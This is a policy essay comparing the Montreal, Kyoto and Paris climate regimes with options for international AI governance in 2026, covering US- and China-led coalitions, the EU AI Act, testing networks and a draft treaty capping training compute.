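The treaty worked. Its members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. In 2022 the US atmospheric agency NOAA reported that the concentration of ozone-depleting chemicals in the mid-latitude stratosphere had fallen just over halfway from its peak to its 1980 level. A UN scientific assessment that year projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

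Scientists can also catch violations by measuring gases in the air, without entering factories. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had declared almost no production. Another team used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

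The United States had strong reasons to support the Montreal Protocol. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited an American government estimate that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, would be about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and $1.4 trillion even if none did. American industry also came to support international limits. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, dropped its opposition in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the replacements.

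### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits for industrialised countries but not for China or India. According to the United Nations treaty record, it needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including from industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. China's emissions didn't count towards that share.

When President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries still had enough emissions between them:

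100 − 36.1 = 63.9%

That was only 8.9 percentage points above the threshold, and Russia had 17.4% of the total. Without Russia, the others fell short:

63.9 − 17.4 = 46.5%

UN News' *UN's Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005) therefore called Russian ratification "vital". Russia used its position to win concessions. At talks in Marrakesh in 2001 it almost doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, and in 2004 the EU backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

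Russia gave up very little. It had promised only to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about a third after the Soviet economy collapsed. That left it with spare emission permits to sell.

In July 1997, before negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions unless it also set limits for developing countries over the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton signed the protocol the following year but never sent it to the Senate, where he needed 67 votes.

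Developing countries reasonably pointed out that rich countries had released most of the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere, and that the average American was emitting about seven times as much as the average Chinese person. But the senators were right that the exemption would matter, because China's emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012. Sunstein thought the United States also had little to gain. He used one estimate that it would bear $325 billion in costs and receive $12 billion in benefits.

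The US Senate has approved some climate agreements. In 2022 it voted 69 to 27 to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. China had already accepted the amendment, and American manufacturers wanted to sell the substitutes.

Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level. By the end of the 2000s, they were more than 15% above it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next commitment period, plus a 30% penalty, but the protocol let any member leave with a year's notice. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, saying that it would otherwise have to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars on emissions credits from abroad. The withdrawal took effect two weeks before the first commitment period ended.

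Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met its emissions target for 2008 to 2012, according to a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen. Nine of the 36 did so by using emissions credits from other countries. The study attributed much of the fall in emissions to the collapse of communist economies and the 2008 financial crisis, so compliance alone doesn't show that the protocol changed much.

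Researchers who have tried to isolate its effect disagree:

- Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) found that countries with Kyoto targets had cut their domestic emissions by about 7%. But the emissions from everything they consumed hadn't fallen, because they imported more carbon-intensive goods.
- Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) built a comparison for each country from a weighted mix of countries without targets, and found very little evidence of any effect.
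- Nada Maamoun (2019), who used a related method, estimated a reduction of about 7%.

The treaty seems most likely to have cut emissions modestly at home while shifting some of them abroad. That is a disappointing result for an agreement that took more than seven years to take effect.

### Why the Paris Agreement was easier to join and to leave

The negotiators of the Paris Agreement made two large changes by counting every country's emissions towards the threshold for entry into force and letting each country choose its own target. A member must submit a new target every five years and report on its progress, but missing the target doesn't break the agreement.

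The self-set targets in the Paris Agreement helped President Obama avoid a Senate vote. He held that the agreement put no binding legal obligations on the United States and so didn't need the Senate's consent, as the law professor Michael Gerrard explains in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American withdrawals. Self-set targets also suited China, which could promise that its emissions would peak by around 2030 without accepting a cap set by other countries.

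Presidents Obama and Xi submitted their ratifications of the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou on 3 September 2016. The agreement needed members that produced 55% of global emissions. China accounted for 20.1% and the United States for 17.9%, which left 17 percentage points for other countries to supply. It took effect on 4 November, four days before Americans elected Donald Trump. Members could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after that date and then had to wait another year, so Trump's first withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020. President Biden rejoined within months and, like Obama, did so without a Senate vote.

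The Paris Agreement has had some effect on targets. When governments adopted it, projections for this century's warming were between 3 and 3.5°C. In 2025, UNEP estimated 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries met all their targets and 2.8°C under their existing policies. Some of that improvement came from cheaper solar panels and batteries, which would have come without the agreement. UNEP also estimated that the second American withdrawal would add about 0.1°C of warming.

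### The regime after the second American exit

| Body | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Out since 27 January 2026 |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 parent treaty | Still a party until 27 February 2027, but inactive |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body | No treaty to leave, but the government has stopped taking part |

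Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), the IPCC and 64 other international bodies. The UN received formal notice on the convention seven weeks later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), and the exit takes a year. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin without another two-thirds vote in the Senate, which approved the convention by 92 to 0 in 1992.

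The United States is the only country ever to have left the Paris Agreement, and when its exit took effect it joined Iran, Libya and Yemen as the only non-members, according to The Independent's *US officially withdraws from Paris Agreement setting 'disturbing precedent'*. Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to replace the American contribution to the UN climate convention's core budget, usually about 22% of the total. Joanna Depledge, a historian of the negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that the regime "will not collapse", though she thought an exit ten years earlier would have been a serious threat.

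Keeping the members is easier than getting them to agree. COP31, the annual UN climate conference, ran two days late in November and failed to adopt its main text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the draft because it lacked a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, while many developing countries complained about money. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for insisting on the fossil fuel language and report that many developing countries were willing to accept the draft. They write for Third World Network, which generally sides with developing countries.

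These quarrels began before the American exit, so the exit probably didn't cause the failure, though it may have made it harder to avoid. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the United States had often acted as a broker in the talks, but Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council thought Trump's negotiators would only have made things worse.

China hasn't taken over as climate leader. It has decided not to host the 2028 climate conference, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Why China is unwilling to be the world's next climate leader* (2026). Hosting would have brought pressure on China to set stricter targets and pay more to poor countries. A person familiar with Beijing's thinking said the government believed it was already leading on renewable technology. China sent $132 billion in clean technology and investment to developing countries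 in 2025, almost as much as the total climate finance from developed countries.

An absent superpower can also interfere. In 2025 the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency to which the United States still belongs, was considering a plan to cut emissions from shipping. The Trump administration threatened countries and individual negotiators with tariffs and visa restrictions if they supported the plan, and governments postponed it.

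### A charge that neither power agreed to

The EU does not need other countries to ratify its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity must pay for the carbon emitted in making these goods, at the price European companies pay. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home.

Suppose that making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, that the European price is €75 a tonne, and that the producer has paid €15 a tonne at home. Once the charge fully applies, the importer owes:

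2 × (75 − 15) = €120

If the exporting country had no carbon price, the importer would owe the EU €150. By charging for carbon itself, the country keeps €30 of that, which gives it a reason to adopt a carbon price even if it opposes European climate policy. Nordhaus's climate clubs would use a broader penalty, applied to all of an outsider's exports.

Until the end of 2025, the EU's carbon border rules only required companies to report emissions. The charge applies to imports from January 2026, but it covers only a small part of their emissions at first and won't apply in full until 2034, so there is little evidence about its effects. *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025), from the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, found that developing countries objected mainly to the EU imposing its own carbon price on them, although some could gain by investing early in low-carbon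 production.

India has protested against the EU's carbon border charge while adapting to it. It has built a carbon market and asked the EU and Britain to recognise the market (IANS, *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade*, 2026). Britain, which starts its own border charge in 2027, agreed in September, but exporters must still prove what they paid (Open Magazine, *UK CBAM Explained*, 2026). Shukla and Shandilya argue in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices* (2026) that the Indian scheme may not qualify in the EU, because it rewards companies for cutting emissions below a target, which may not count as paying a carbon price. Meanwhile, small Indian steel exporters face higher costs and weaker European demand (Das, *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, 2026).

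China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. It had planned to do so for years, so the EU's carbon charge on imports may have affected the timing more than the decision. At COP31, Chinese negotiators pressed for language on free trade in green goods, which would help them argue against such charges. The United States hasn't adopted a national carbon price, and in August 2025 it won a European promise of more flexibility in applying the charge.

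An earlier European rule of this kind failed. In 2012 the EU made airlines pay for their emissions on all flights to and from Europe, including the part of the journey outside it. China told its airlines not to comply, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights that November. India's objections haven't stopped the border charge, but the US and China haven't yet jointly resisted it.

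### What the IPCC achieved

The IPCC was the main model for the UN Panel. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, with support from Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. Its first report, in 1990, helped start the negotiations that led to the UNFCCC, and later reports informed the Kyoto and Paris talks.

Governments that disagreed about climate policy have used the same IPCC findings, which is a strict test of a shared scientific assessment. After George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, his administration asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's work. The academy broadly supported it, and Bush cited the academy's findings in a speech that still opposed the protocol. The US Environmental Protection Agency also relied heavily on IPCC reports in 2009, when it found that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding was the legal basis for American emission rules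 until the agency rescinded it in February 2026.

The IPCC gave governments that wanted to act a common scientific basis, and made it harder for others to say the science was too uncertain. But it couldn't change governments' interests or make large emitters accept limits they didn't want. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990.

American scientists still take part in the IPCC. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions in the current round of reports, with universities and philanthropists raising money for travel. The US government has historically supplied about 30% of the IPCC's voluntary funding, roughly $67 million in all. It gave nothing in 2025 and has also given up its say over the summaries for policymakers, as Resources' *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action* notes.

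The IPCC's worst recent dispute is among the governments that remain in it, over when to publish the next three reports. Many developed countries and small island states want them in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. These countries say more time would protect the quality of the science and let more countries contribute. On the slowest of the four schedules under discussion, the last report would appear in July 2029, according to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

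The IPCC decides by consensus, and by October governments had failed at six meetings in a row to agree on a schedule for its seventh assessment (AR7). On 4 December they agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the schedule decision again, until March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Robert Vautard, one of its senior scientists, called this "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

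Governments can't hold up the UN Panel's reports like this, because the panel publishes without their approval, but its reports also lack their endorsement. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed two separate reports for this reason. The UN would run a broad one that many governments could see as legitimate, and independent scientists would write a faster one on the risks of advanced AI. Something like this now exists, with the UN Panel alongside the International AI Safety Report, which began with the 2023 Bletchley summit and which Bengio also chairs.

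### Where AI differs from pollution

The climate regime is the closest current test of an agreement that has lost a superpower, but frontier AI would be a harder one. The United States produces about 11% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so the Paris Agreement still covers most emissions, including all of China's. A frontier AI agreement without the United States would leave out nearly three-quarters of the compute and the most capable models. The remaining members' emission cuts also still contribute to the total reduction, whereas how well a limit on frontier AI works depends on whoever restrains itself least.

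Frontier AI has few developers, which is an advantage for regulators. In this respect it is more like the ozone problem than the climate problem. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and governments could regulate them directly, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels.

The comparison with ozone fails mainly because a more capable AI model has no substitute. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell other refrigerants to the same customers, whose refrigerators would still work. A company that agreed not to build a more capable model would have no equivalent product to sell, and a government that wanted the model for military use would have none to buy. The comparison works better for safeguards that cost little and don't make a model less useful. Companies might adopt these as readily as they adopted the new refrigerants, and a treaty could then help spread them.

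AI also changes much faster than the climate. Climate change happens over decades, so governments could spend seven years bringing Kyoto into force and then try again with Paris. A country that left Paris and raised its emissions would do little extra damage during its year of notice. In AI, a year is longer than China's lag behind the United States, so a country could follow the rules during its notice period while preparing a project that other members couldn't match quickly. An AI treaty would need a much faster way to respond to a withdrawal.

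Outsiders can also measure pollution without the polluter's help. The United States has stopped reporting its emissions to the UN, but researchers can still estimate its carbon dioxide output closely from energy data. Training an AI model produces no distinctive emissions for outsiders to measure. The European border charge also depends on physical goods, such as steel, that officials can stop at a port. A similar rule for AI could cover models that companies sell in Europe, but not one that a laboratory in California or Hangzhou kept for its own use.

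The Montreal Protocol's rules for changing its limits may be its most useful feature for AI governance. Members can tighten the limit on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of both developed and developing countries. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, without another round of ratifications. Members used such votes in the early 1990s to turn the original 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out.

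A treaty that capped training compute would need a similar rule, because developers keep learning to do more with fewer chips. The United States accepted the rule in 1987, when it wanted stricter limits than most other countries did. But neither the United States nor China has much reason today to let other governments outvote it on what its own laboratories may build.

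## What is the case for going ahead without one or both?

The case for going ahead without one or both superpowers is that waiting for both would take too long or give one of them too much control over the terms. Few people think that leaving one out is ideal. Some supporters would exclude China, and others would carry on without the United States. A third group wants middle powers, such as the EU, Japan, India and Brazil, to write rules without waiting for either.

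### A US-led coalition without China

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an ambitious version of the first option in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and deny chips to its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and it would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the coalition's terms than competing.

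Amodei later gave two more reasons to want a lead. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he suggested that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that democracies could use some of their lead to build AI more carefully.

American officials make a more practical case. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said that no existing group was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy", according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). He presented Pax Silica as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, whose emphasis on "digital sovereignty" he thought would lead countries to duplicate each other's investments. A small group can also start projects quickly. Six months after the launch, Helberg cited an aid package for Panama, a manufacturing course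 with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026).

Distrust of China is another reason for keeping the coalition small. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that partnership with authoritarian governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, give more specific reasons to distrust rules written in Beijing. One Chinese standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and negative" information, which in practice includes facts the Communist Party finds inconvenient. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss 4 June 1989, when Chinese troops crushed the Tiananmen Square protests.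 Even after researchers remove the basic filters from downloaded copies, the models reflect the political content of their training data.

This is good evidence that China's AI rules serve the Communist Party, but it is little evidence about whether China would keep an agreement on dangerous AI. If anything, it suggests that Beijing can make its developers follow detailed rules when it wants to. The harder questions are whether Beijing would want to enforce such an agreement, and whether anyone outside China could check that it had.

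The coalition that exists also differs from the one Amodei described. In June 2026, 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), which was broader than Pax Silica's own declaration. It lists the signatories' shared values as "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law". It doesn't mention democracy or human rights, and it doesn't commit anyone to test a model or hold one back. Pax Silica's partners include Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which can offer minerals, money and energy but which the research group Freedom House rates as "Not Free".

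Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who leads the Future of Life Institute, attacked Amodei's strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control AI that is much more capable than people, so democracies that won a race to build it would lose control of it just as China would. Amodei answers that a lead gives democracies time to work on control. That works only if the lead is long enough. It is about six months at present, and nobody knows how long the work would take. By November 2026 Amodei himself wanted legislation to make American developers slow down.

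Wong and Fedasiuk object for a different reason. They want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they think it should compete inside multilateral bodies "rather than work exclusively with like-minded partners". They point out that export controls may slow China's developers but don't determine who writes the rules in countries where Chinese companies already sell AI. American companies could then face foreign rules that their own government hadn't tried to shape.

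### An order without the United States

Governments that want to proceed without Washington mainly argue that it would be illegitimate for a few rich countries and companies to decide AI's future alone, since AI will affect people everywhere. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres warned against leaving that future to "the whims of a few billionaires". The Group of 77 and China had already rejected "technological monopolies" at a summit in Havana in 2023. President Xi told the Shanghai conference in July that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo performance by one country (quoted in Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*).

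Supporters of going ahead also object to giving one government a veto it doesn't formally have. If the UN needed American consent for its work on AI, that work could stop or restart after every American presidential election. The other 192 members would have to plan around an election in which their citizens can't vote.

However, an institution needs more than a large membership to be legitimate. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a stricter standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They gave particular weight to the continuing consent of democracies, because many governments don't represent their people. They also asked whether an institution avoids serious injustice, does more good than the feasible alternatives, and follows its own rules and stated goals.

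The UN Panel does fairly well by this standard. Most of the world's large democracies voted to appoint it, and it publishes its findings. Some democracies have signed up to WAICO, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but it has not yet done enough to judge whether it beats the alternatives.

The signatories themselves expect different things from WAICO. Ethiopia's technology ministry linked membership to the country's "digital transformation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). An Indonesian deputy minister called the organization integral to "equitable technology transfer", while a Russian deputy prime minister hoped to use it to promote Russian AI abroad, as Starr reported. China's own offer is modest so far. It has promised 5,000 training opportunities over five years. If it divided these equally among WAICO's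 other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year:

5,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 37 ≈ 27

China may also be a less dependable supplier than its supporters hope. In August, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, reported that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of the leading Chinese models. If it did, WAICO's members could lose access to the technology that makes membership attractive.

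The most serious objection to this approach is that Chinese influence could replace American influence. Wong and Fedasiuk describe three ways in which Chinese rules may spread:

- **Technical standards.** Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies in 2025, many of them on AI and the internet.
- **Regional agreements.** In September 2025 China and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, made plans for a joint network on AI safety.
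- **Infrastructure.** Since 2017, Chinese companies' investments and contracts for digital infrastructure abroad have come to over $22 billion, spread over 106 countries.

The third seems the most important to them. A ministry that already uses Huawei servers and Chinese advisers may copy Chinese regulations because it's convenient. An American company would then have to build a censored version of its product for that country, leave the market, or censor its main product.

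Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that people disagree about whether China's many proposals show real influence or just a lot of paperwork. Their argument is a reason for the United States to take part, but a weak reason for other countries to stop. An African government that wants training and computing power can't get them from a country that isn't taking part.

Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued in *Global AI governance* (2024) that rivalry between states made a powerful new central institution unlikely, and that governments would do better to strengthen and coordinate existing ones. That is roughly what the UN can do without Washington, though this approach has little to offer on dangerous frontier models.

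### What middle powers could do together

At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged the middle powers to act together. He said that Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that it wouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose contributors include Yoshua Bengio, suggests that middle powers pool their money, talent and compute to build their own advanced AI. This would make them less dependent on either superpower and give them bargaining power, but it might also add another competitor to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% if each team sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

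Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens made the opposite proposal in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Members of their coalition would give up developing superintelligence and put growing pressure on everyone else to do the same, partly by restricting trade. Middle powers have some leverage because the chip industry depends on Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory, but they would find it hard to use against Washington. The Dutch machines contain American parts, and South Korea relies on American troops for its defence.

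### How a large market can bind foreign companies

The EU already has a less confrontational tool, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the Brussels effect. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it may then follow them everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more than making one.

Suppose an American developer earns €5 billion a year in Europe and would have to spend €200 million to comply with EU law. It will comply. If a separate European version would cost another €300 million, the developer will apply the European rules worldwide, unless lost sales or delays elsewhere would cost it more than that.

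Frontier AI fits only half of this account. A developer usually trains one main model, so a safety test it runs for Europe also benefits users in Brazil. But it can easily release that model in some countries and not others. Apple delayed several AI features in the EU, and Meta held back some of its Llama models there. Wong and Fedasiuk attribute both decisions to friction with European law. Apple objected to a competition law, but a developer could respond to the AI Act in the same way.

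The AI Act applies to any company that places an AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that could pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is about what 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do in a month at 40% of their top speed. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

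In May 2026 the EU's institutions agreed to postpone part of the Act, so its timetable now looks like this:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
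| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys, originally due in August 2027 |

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models by signing a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, despite the US government's hostility to foreign AI rules. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese company was on the list of signatories the European Commission published that August.

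A company that hasn't signed the code must still obey the law, but European officials have less influence over a Chinese developer with few European customers and no office in the EU. In January 2025, for example, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights and run them.

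The AI Act therefore gives Europe more influence over American developers than over Chinese ones, even though the US government opposes it more loudly than China's does. It also gives the AI Office information about frontier models that the UN Panel can't demand. But the Act doesn't cover military AI, and a developer can keep a model out of Europe. No frontier developer has publicly dropped a project because of the Act, so it has not yet passed the test for limits on dangerous development.

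Washington can also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. The European Commission insisted that its laws were not up for negotiation. Three months later it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, but European companies had pressed it as well as Washington, so it is hard to say how much the threat mattered.

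If middle powers acted together, retaliation would be harder because Washington would have to punish several large markets at once. One sign of movement in this direction is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and also covers foreign companies that serve Korean users. But Japan prefers voluntary guidance, and India has chosen to rely mostly on existing laws, so middle powers are still some way from a common set of rules.

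### A treaty and a network of testers

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Parties to its Framework Convention must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can apply the treaty's rules or address the risks in another way. The treaty exempts national security.

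The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, so no single country can block it. The United States took part in the negotiations, where it and several allies reportedly pushed for the flexibility on private companies. The Biden administration signed the treaty the day it opened for signature, but the United States has not ratified it. The negotiators weakened the text partly to accommodate the United States, which may never be bound by it.

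But American reluctance doesn't explain why European governments were slow to ratify the treaty. It was still not in force at the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature.

Government testers have made more practical progress. In 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States set up a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that evaluate advanced models. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

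The network's third joint exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses. All ten members except the United States took part. Members such as Singapore and Kenya can evidently compare test methods on already available models without American help. But they would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased American model, and China is not in the network.

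### Which countries have joined both groups?

Most governments don't want to choose between the United States and China. WAICO's 37 named signatories and the 24 Pax Silica partners that Starr listed in July have only one country in common, Kazakhstan.

That makes the two groups look like rival blocs, but most countries belong to neither. Of the 24 Pax Silica partners, 23 are states and the other is the EU. The number of states that have signed at least one of the two agreements is therefore:

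37 + 23 − 1 = 59

Of the UN's 193 members, 134 had signed neither. If the EU's signature counts for its 22 other member states, 112 still remain. According to these lists, they include Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

The small overlap in membership may also reflect which countries each group attracts more than which side countries take. Pax Silica looks for countries that make chips, supply minerals or have money to invest, while WAICO appeals mostly to developing countries that want more access to AI. Indonesia's economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two had different priorities.

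The State Department seems to disagree. In August, Reuters saw an undated draft letter from the department to the 35 governments that had signed the AI opportunity statement. The draft warned them that they couldn't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". According to The Jerusalem Post, it added, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

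Washington would find it awkward to punish Kazakhstan, as a warning to others, for joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The article also notes that Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement doesn't mention any duty to share data, computing power or controlled technology. Helberg said in January that minerals were less sensitive than chipmaking, which would give Washington a reason to tolerate Kazakhstan's membership in both groups.

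Kazakhstan has shown no sign of backing down. The day after WAICO's signing ceremony, President Tokayev offered to host its first meeting in Astana (Bland, 2026, *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting*). In November, Kemelova (2026) was still writing about the country's two partnerships in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*.

Joining Pax Silica doesn't guarantee easier access to American chips, and staying out of WAICO doesn't either.

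| Country | WAICO | Pax Silica | Named in the November 2026 US licence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Malaysia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thailand | No | No | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | No |

The official reason for the rule is the risk that buyers will divert chips. That fits the list of countries better than punishment for joining WAICO, which is how Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia might see it, because Thailand and Singapore got the same treatment without joining. Thailand and Malaysia also rank third and fourth for net exports of AI hardware, according to IMF figures that Starr cites, so a great deal of equipment passes through them. The rule also restored older licence requirements for three broad groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster explain. Those groups have long included Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United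 Arab Emirates, all Pax Silica partners.

India has gone furthest towards the American side without giving up its other ties. It signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), but it still belongs to BRICS alongside China and Russia. It probably stayed out of WAICO more because of its long rivalry with China than because of any view about AI.

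Some smaller countries work with US allies on AI governance and have also signed the WAICO agreement. Kenya, for example, tests models with Britain and Japan in the network of institutes. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026, although the convention is based on human rights and WAICO's agreement on national sovereignty. If the United States made countries choose, it might keep some partners out of WAICO, but it would also be asking governments like these to give up Chinese training and technology. Pax Silica has not yet promised them anything comparable.

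## What is the case for including both, and can they agree?

Without the United States, middle powers can still compare test methods and China can still train African officials. But limits on frontier development need both superpowers, because either could undo the effect of the other's restraint. China is only about half a year behind the United States, which has nearly three-quarters of the world's compute.

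Neither government wants to be the first to limit its AI development. In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance asked whether China would pause if the United States did, and worried that Americans would be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that President Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. A joint limit would address Vance's worry, but only if each side could check that the other was complying.

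### Treaties that would start with two countries

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Aaron Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The treaty's main limits depend on how many operations a developer uses to train a model.

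| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed, but the government must report it in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The ceiling is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would even rule out repeating DeepSeek's V3 from 2024. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of one) in the data, and V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

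6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

People could keep using existing models, though the draft also limits how much further those models may be trained. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach the training ceiling, so smaller collections matter little.

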